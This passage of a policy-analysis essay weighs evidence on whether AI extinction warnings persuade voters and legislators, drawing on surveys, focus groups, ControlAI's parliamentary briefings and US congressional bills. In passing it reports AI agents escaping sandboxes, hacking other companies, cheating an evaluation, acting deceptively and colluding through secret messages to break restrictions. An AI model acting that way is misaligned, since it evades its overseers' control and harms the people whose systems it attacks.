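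The LessWrong post also cites behaviour outside the trial. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while the data centre petition in small-town Pennsylvania collected six times that number of signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because joining a protest takes far more effort than signing a petition.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

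Critics of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement said that talk of extinction would draw attention away from other harms. The editors of Nature agreed, and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their demand that people stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee also called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to be distracted by them, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

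Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about extinction, one about present harms and one about the benefits of AI. A fourth group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the three groups.

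People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The change is modest, but they read only five headlines, and the result appeared twice. It is also direct evidence that extinction warnings affect people's views, which a ranking can't provide.

If the warnings distracted people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, the same readers should have become less worried about them. The table shows the change in their ratings of those harms, compared with people who read nothing. The last column is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably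 look true by chance.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
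| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predicted. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made some people slightly more worried about AI in general.

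This answers the objection well as a claim about individual readers, but the critics can reply that their real worry was about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, but a committee can hold only so many hearings and a regulator has only so many staff. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants for rankings, which do force a choice, but their article concentrates on ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the objection, but leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

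There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concludes that the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or even grown alongside such talk. It might have grown faster otherwise. California passed SB 53 and its chatbot law in the same year, so at least one legislature acted on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

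### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used surveys to compare the audience's views at the start and end of the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

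The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad bands and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

Newcomers' estimates moved the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but admit that the group is too small to conclude much from.

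This audience was very unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. They had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. The survey had no comparison group, and although it was anonymous, some respondents may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates both before and after the talk.

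Soares tested his own strategy on an audience that had come to hear it, and Seismic tested its preferred strategy with a method that suits short, relatable messages. Neither study measured what people did afterwards. The Harvard event does suggest that an hour of argument can persuade interested newcomers, and a single survey sentence is a poor test of an argument that long.

### Why extinction might be a weak message

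Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for extinction's poor results:

- **People avoid thinking about death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, and they protect themselves by dismissing the message.
- **People underestimate exponential growth.** A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feels unrealistic to them.
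- **People engage most with what relates to their own lives.** Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child.

They add that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. After the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot, such deaths may have seemed more frequent than they are. Advocates for child safety can cite cases like his, but in 2025 those who feared extinction had no comparable case to cite.

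All of this comes from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. The first explanation, about death, fits their own results badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, and the stories about children that focus groups brought up were about suicide, yet both themes did better than extinction. They also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in raising public concern. They say it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is a reasonable defence of the third explanation, but the film's success counts against the first, since millions of viewers watched a film about mass death and didn't shut it out.

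The LessWrong post attributes a different third explanation to Trippenbach and colleagues, that extinction leaves nobody to rescue and so makes people feel powerless. They didn't argue this, but it is plausible. *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, a FrameWorks Institute guide for people who communicate about AI, likewise recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm. If powerlessness is the problem, advocates could keep the warning and give people something to do about the risk.

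People may also distrust dramatic claims about AI, whether they come from campaigners who warn of extinction or companies that promise miracles. The consultancy Teneo ran a randomised test of arguments in favour of AI on 2,004 British adults. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports that a fairly modest promise did better than more dramatic visions of how AI might transform society.

The simplest explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated catastrophic outcomes as clearly less likely than present harms, but about equally serious if they happened. Someone who believes this has an ordinary reason to sign the petition about jobs first, so we don't need a psychological defence to explain the choice. If this explanation is right, advocates would need to offer evidence that the danger is real, because a more relatable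 story about something else wouldn't change that belief.

### How worried are people already?

Accounts of Seismic's findings conflict on whether public concern about loss of control has fallen. The LessWrong post says the foundation found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, say it has held steady at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's own.

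The second claim is more believable. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, and one survey can't measure a change over two years. A fall from 67% to 36% would have to come from comparing it with an earlier poll, perhaps one with different wording or in different countries. The Seismic Foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), gives no figure for loss of control among its main findings, which include worry about AI replacing relationships (60%) and causing mass unemployment (57%). Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't report a collapse in concern, though it would have strengthened their case against extinction messages. Until someone identifies the two polls behind the drop, advocates shouldn't rely on it.

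A steady 60% would mean that, when asked, people are about as worried about loss of control as about relationships or jobs. Few of them raise the subject themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked Britons to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, without suggesting any. An estimated 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. This difference between agreement and salience is the main reason Seismic wants to start with other concerns. Its 2025 survey found AI well down the list of problems that people considered important, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

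Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the 2023 statement came out and barely changed with the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide after the news of Raine's death. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as support for leading with children. But the comparison is between a real death and statements and meetings, so it may only show that events move people more than warnings do. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that August. Trippenbach and colleagues dismiss this as a side effect of the suicide story, but if some people who came to read about suicide went on to read about extinction, that is the effect their strategy needs.

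AI seems to have become a more prominent public concern by 2026. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll in advanced and emerging economies in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry as a concern. Other measures have moved slowly. The share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Both polls predate the warnings that reached Congress in September, so neither can show whether those warnings changed opinion.

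The terms used to describe AI also affect public confidence in it. In an Ipsos survey covered in Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 51% of people worldwide had confidence in AI built for a single task, such as translation, but confidence fell when they heard terms like "super intelligence". Lower confidence does not necessarily help campaigners, because people can distrust a technology without wanting to do anything about it.

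### Testing the reasons together

None of these studies compared a message giving both reasons with a message giving only one, though that comparison matters most for advocacy that openly states both. Hoes and Gilardi showed each group one kind of headline, Seismic kept weapons and extinction apart, and the British trial scored each harm separately.

The closest evidence on this question comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held in late July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

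The script followed the "accepted frame first" pattern. It opened with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then moved on to catastrophe, including people who use AI to do enormous damage and AI that threatens humanity by itself. It ended with six proposals:

- federal testing of AI systems;
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for emergencies;
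- tighter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more local control over data centres.

In the first round, people supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, which is encouraging for advocates who would rather leave out the catastrophic rationale. But the proposals did not include a cap on the size of models, which Gladstone suggested, or a ban on building superintelligence, and those measures depend most on that rationale.

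The catastrophic part of the first script didn't work well. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people no longer saw warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

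This fits the simple explanation for the weakness of extinction warnings better than the psychological ones, because the subject was still frightening and remote from most people's lives, but now there was evidence. It also complicates Trippenbach and colleagues' worry that science fiction films make the danger seem like entertainment. The second script acknowledged the resemblance to Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the films may have given them a familiar reference point.

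Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting hold of chips, and some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Most of those men still supported a binding international agreement, so their security concerns didn't necessarily lead them to support an arms race.

Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, and it had no comparison group. It also changed more than the incident between the two rounds. For instance, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and argued that AI is dehumanising, which participants received much better. Most importantly, everyone heard about the present harms first. Engagious assumed from the start that it needed to win credibility with familiar problems before raising catastrophe, and it never tried the opposite order, so its results can't show whether opening with familiar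 problems was necessary.

A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to six groups: no message, the catastrophic rationale alone, the security rationale alone, both together, jobs and children alone, and jobs and children followed by catastrophe. Everyone could then be offered the same two petitions, one for incident reporting and one for a limit on training, to see whether the reason affects how much regulation people will support. If a quarter of the people who read only the security message signed a petition, roughly the overall rate in the British trial, the researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 7,500 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% among those who read both reasons. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that price, recruiting 7,500 would cost about $62,000.

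## Does speaking openly of extinction persuade legislators?

The people in those message tests read a sentence or a few headlines. A British legislator who agrees to meet ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, gets about 45 minutes of explanation and can ask questions. Legislators also judge the source, because lobbyists approach them constantly. And they have to defend in public whatever they sign. The extra time should make a warning of extinction more persuasive than it was in the surveys, but having to defend it could make it less persuasive, because politicians don't want to look like cranks.

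Most legislators also know little about AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians ControlAI met were only somewhat familiar with it. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An advocate who reaches such an office early may not have to change anyone's mind, because nobody there has an opinion yet.

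### The argument for candour

In an essay MIRI published in the summer of 2025, Nate Soares urged people who fear extinction to say so "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He argues that listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously when advocates treat it as obvious and serious, and that they will treat the belief as shameful if advocates seem ashamed of it. He suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't.

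Soares also thinks a weak proposal looks suspicious when its supporters voice large fears, which was his complaint about SB 1047. Similarly, he writes on the book's website that arguments about issues the speaker considers secondary "won't quite seem to make sense" to listeners. He expects those listeners to conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something, and to look for allies elsewhere.

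Soares uses "courage" to mean what people say, not how forcefully they say it. An advocate can tell a senator that the two of them needn't agree about superintelligence and offer to work together "in areas where our interests overlap". So Soares would let an advocate work on bioterrorism with a sceptical senator, as long as the senator knew it wasn't the advocate's main worry.

Some readers of the essay agreed with its aim but not with all of its advice. One warned that if you treat a claim as obvious when it isn't, listeners may wonder whether you think they are idiots, and preferred to state the concern plainly and signal which parts might sound strange. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty and that it helps to keep the listener's beliefs in mind. Another worried that legislators would hear the familiar trick of demanding attention for a tiny chance of an enormous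 disaster. Soares thought that people who retreat to that argument do a lot of damage, because most people who have studied the danger don't consider it tiny.

The website gives four objections to avoiding the subject of extinction:

1. It is dishonest, and people are good at spotting dishonesty.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because frank conversations with officials have gone well.
3. The measures that would stop deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop superintelligence.
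4. There may be too little time to start with familiar problems and work up to superintelligence.

The first is partly a prediction about listeners, and Soares does not test whether legislators can tell a sincere worry about bioterrorism from a strategic one. The second depends on how well the frank conversations really went. The fourth depends on when superintelligence might arrive.

The third is the most convincing, at least for someone with MIRI's goals. MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and said that nothing less would prevent disaster. It also noted that policymakers mostly work through compromise. No government would order a worldwide shutdown to prevent fraud, so MIRI has to explain its real reason eventually. An advocate who only wants companies to report incidents has less need to bring up catastrophe, since the American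 focus groups supported that measure whether or not they feared one.

### Praise for the book

Soares cites the reception of advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as evidence that people are ready for blunt talk. He recalls approaching only seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, called it a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but still thought the book's proposals deserved "serious consideration".

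This is a better response than most people would have predicted for a book with that title, but seven people is a very small sample. Even if Soares had chosen them at random, strong praise from five of the seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. He didn't choose them at random, and people who dislike a book seldom write a blurb for it.

Soares acknowledges some of the other filters. Few of the celebrities he cold-emailed replied, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Nearly everyone he had a slight personal connection to responded well, but he and his colleagues lost track of who they had asked.

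The security professionals whose praise appears on the website had also mostly left government, so they could speak more freely than members of Congress. Several members praised the book privately, but none had been willing to endorse it publicly when Soares wrote his essay. He sees this as a sign that public conversation lags behind private opinion. It could also mean that members were being polite to an author, or that they agreed with him but thought voters wouldn't.

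Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. Although he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, and thought this could start within three years.

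The guests had underestimated him, and other advocates may make the same mistake. But nobody at the dinner persuaded him, because he already believed it. Officials who accept a dinner invitation from people worried about AI are more likely than their colleagues to share that worry. Some people have also told Soares that politicians may say what they think their supporters want to hear.

A politician who engages with the argument about catastrophe may still not support the policy it is meant to justify. JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the race to superintelligence, when an interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real issue. Both interpretations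 could be right, since Vance took the danger seriously enough to discuss it but gave a security reason for carrying on.

The number of members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40, about 7% of Congress, by July 2026, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. The essay gives a doubling time of roughly 5.5 months, but that can't describe the whole period, because going from five members to 40 in three and a half years means doubling about every 14 months. By the essay's count, only about three members push for safety even when doing so hurts them.

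### How ControlAI briefed Parliament

ControlAI has tried speaking openly of extinction on a larger scale and recorded the results. It began systematically briefing British parliamentarians in November 2024, with about three staff working on the briefings and no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026. A parliamentarian attended all but 14 in person. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%, and nearly all the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

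The briefers opened by showing parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and letting them read the signatories' names. Some parliamentarians remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. The briefers avoided announcing at the start that AI might kill everyone, because García Martínez had found that this prompts the question "How so?", which a campaigner can't answer with much authority. Next, they explained that developers grow AI systems from data rather than writing them line by line, so even experts can't see exactly how the systems work. They brought press articles, polls and research in which models had schemed against their developers. They also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before anyone uses them.

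They could also quote a minister, Peter Kyle, who said in his Munich speech of February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". This was a much blunter warning than anything in the press release about the institute's new name.

Sometimes a parliamentarian objected that the heads of AI companies were exaggerating to attract investors. The briefers answered that scientists with no such interest were also worried, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Another parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Briefers can respond to such objections in a meeting, which isn't possible with a survey message.

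García Martínez also warns against changing the message for each party, because people will notice the inconsistency. Parliamentarians have to repeat an argument in their own words to colleagues and constituents, and they can't do that with an argument tailored only to them. An advocate who told Labour members about jobs and Conservatives about China would risk members noticing the difference, since ControlAI's supporters were introducing their colleagues to the organisation.

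### What more than 100 parliamentarians signed

At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asked for public support of a short statement that included the word "extinction". By May 2025 about one in three of the parliamentarians it had briefed had signed, although staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on had said that nobody would sign anything containing that word. By February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters from across the parties.

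The signatories committed themselves to less than the word "extinction" suggests, though. In the first sentence of the statement, they attribute the warning about extinction to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads, which is accurate even if the warning is mistaken. They then say in their own voice that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that specialised AI is good for growth and public services. Finally, they ask for the binding regulation on the most powerful systems that the government had already promised, so a Labour MP who signed was supporting their own government's commitment.

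Because ControlAI openly cites both extinction and security, its results can't show how well the extinction argument would work alone. But a large share of the people who heard the full explanation were not put off by the word "extinction".

The fullest assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster, and more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

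These figures imply that many signatures came from outside the meetings. Even if all 160 meetings were with new people, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures, leaving 47 from politicians who signed by email or before a meeting started. lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten supporters to emails from constituents. García Martínez reports that support spread much more easily once 40 or 50 people had signed, so others probably followed their colleagues. Legislators seem to be persuaded partly by seeing who has already agreed, as the briefers expected when they opened with a list of names.

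lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest in recent British politics. That depends on whom you count. About half of the Westminster signatories were MPs, and the table uses MPs alone. The yearly rates are calculated from the totals and periods in the assessment.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
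| ControlAI | Its statement on AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion on climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

On this measure, ControlAI matched an established climate campaign and did worse than the other two. That is still impressive, given its tiny staff and a subject few MPs had heard of. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, had far more staff and the backing of more than 100 other organisations. It also secured the Climate Change Act 2008.

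### Did government policy or any bill change?

ControlAI's supporters soon went beyond the statement and raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records one of the debates, in which a peer insisted "I am no Luddite" and asked for safeguards and an international agreement. In March, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs sponsored it.

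Then, on 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. Soares had asked for this kind of proposal, one severe enough to match the fear. Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, people who tried to build a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to anyone who deliberately worked on automating AI research, which the leading companies were already doing. Britain would also have to seek an international ban.

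The drafters defined superintelligence without mentioning extinction. Their definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel used similar language in the Commons, describing "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and saying that Britain had to "take back control" to be truly sovereign, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This language presents the catastrophic risk as a threat to the state, which is fair because a system that could overpower the army and the police would threaten the state.

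Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the bill and pursue a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They too called superintelligence a "national and international security threat".

The government had already refused to back a ban. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Such a bill has little chance without government support, because backbenchers get very little parliamentary time. When Lord Goldsmith, one of the signatories, asked about international rules on superintelligence, a minister answered that Britain would keep regulating most AI "at the point of use" through existing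 regulators (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So the government hadn't delivered the binding regulation requested in ControlAI's original statement either.

The government's position shifted that autumn. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan was also considering whether the cyber security bill could help organisations identify and report near misses, but didn't propose the shutdown power in Sobel's amendment to the same bill. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British safeguards.

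Burnham went further on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The 70 legislators had asked him to use that presidency for an international agreement, but they had wanted a ban, which his four guardrails don't include.

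ControlAI may have contributed to this. It had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but that was before Burnham took over, and he attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The committee cited AI agents that had broken out of test environments. ControlAI had at least made dozens of legislators familiar with the issue the ministers were discussing.

ControlAI was also mostly trying to persuade people who don't make government policy. lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but only about one between ministers and ControlAI.

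### North America and Germany

ControlAI has since taken the same approach abroad. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*.

In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and more than 30 had given their support by August. ControlAI (2026) says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, at which its staff and MIRI's chief executive testified. The German campaign includes a security rationale too, asking for protection from superintelligence as "a national security priority".

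The American results are harder to judge. With little more than one full-time post, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. It publishes the number of supporters in Britain and Canada, but its summary doesn't include a number for the United States. Meetings measure access, and Gladstone had plenty of access but did not get its main proposals adopted.

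### Persuasion, or agreement that was already there?

Parliamentarians sign many statements, and this one required no vote, no money and no break with their party. Signing the September letter was a bigger step for Labour members, who were asking their own prime minister to change a position his government had just announced. The numbers fell as the requests got harder, from about 46 MPs on the statement to 11 sponsors of the amendment.

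Supporters may also have agreed with ControlAI before it briefed them. People who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more worried than those who ignore the email, and the conversion rate leaves out everyone who never replied. Most of those briefed knew little about AI, so few can have held a firm view on superintelligence. But they may already have been wary of technology companies or keen on regulation, and if so, almost any warning would have won them over.

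ControlAI never tried a different warning with similar parliamentarians, so nobody knows whether a briefing on deepfakes and cyberattacks would have won more signatures for binding regulation. It could have tested this by assigning the two briefings at random, but with 70 parliamentarians in each group, it could have reliably detected only a very large difference, such as 33% signing after one briefing and 57% after the other.

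In an essay, the head of CeSIA doubts that single meetings change much. The essay cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. This is compatible with ControlAI's success, because someone with no opinion needs only a small push to sign a statement, though they would need a far larger one to fight for a ban.

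CeSIA's head mostly sides with Soares. The essay describes a joint letter that about ten organisations sent to an international body. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI, but the letter named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading at the first one they disagreed with. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. But its head still thinks it can make sense to be less blunt in a first meeting, if the advocate can win something that doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk.

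Timing is the hardest objection to answer. A friend of Soares who helped to draft SB 1047 pointed out that candour that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. ControlAI's briefings support this point, since they relied on the 2023 statement, the first International AI Safety Report, experiments on scheming models and Kyle's speech, none of which existed at the start of 2023. García Martínez also credits the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development with making parliamentarians more receptive. But Jeremie Harris remembers officials listening to frank warnings before ChatGPT came out, so candour may not simply work better the later it comes.

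## What did the extinction warnings of September 2026 change in Washington?

Campaigners who warn legislators about extinction usually have to rely on other people's authority, as ControlAI did by opening its briefings with a list of famous signatories. In September 2026, members of Congress heard the warning from people who were building AI systems. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

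Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days, but three months later Congress still had not enacted a law on the danger Coxon described.

### The warning

Coxon had worked on pretraining for about three years, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity.

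Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at over 10% within ten years. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board the day after Coxon's post. He wrote that without better alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

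Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Little of it was new. Geoffrey Hinton had publicly put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios suggests that 10% can be researchers' shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while to everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

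The companies' leaders responded quickly. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would lobby Congress for mandatory safety requirements and work for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to pass a law, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). By 13 September Amodei had asked AI firms to slow down, as AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) reports.

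Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes the conditions Amodei later set for slowing down. He would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. Otherwise he wanted democracies to slow down while using export controls on chips and much better security at their labs to keep China from catching up. He therefore combined a catastrophic reason for slowing down with a security reason for limiting the slowdown.

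### Most of the bills came first

Legislators had been reacting to events since July, when the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged similar incidents. In August Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, asked the heads of all three companies to pause development, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He cited the new viruses that researchers had made with AI and the loss of control.

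On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, described how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that more than 1,000 of its agents had found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

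Alex Sobel introduced his British bill on 8 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described the campaigns for a ban in both countries a few hours before Coxon posted.

| Measure | Sponsors | In public since | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | September 2025 | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI |
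| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | July 2026 | Require audits and transparency reports from leading developers |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Before Coxon's post | Require developers to build in a shutdown that a person can trigger |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | 3 September 2026 | Publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely |
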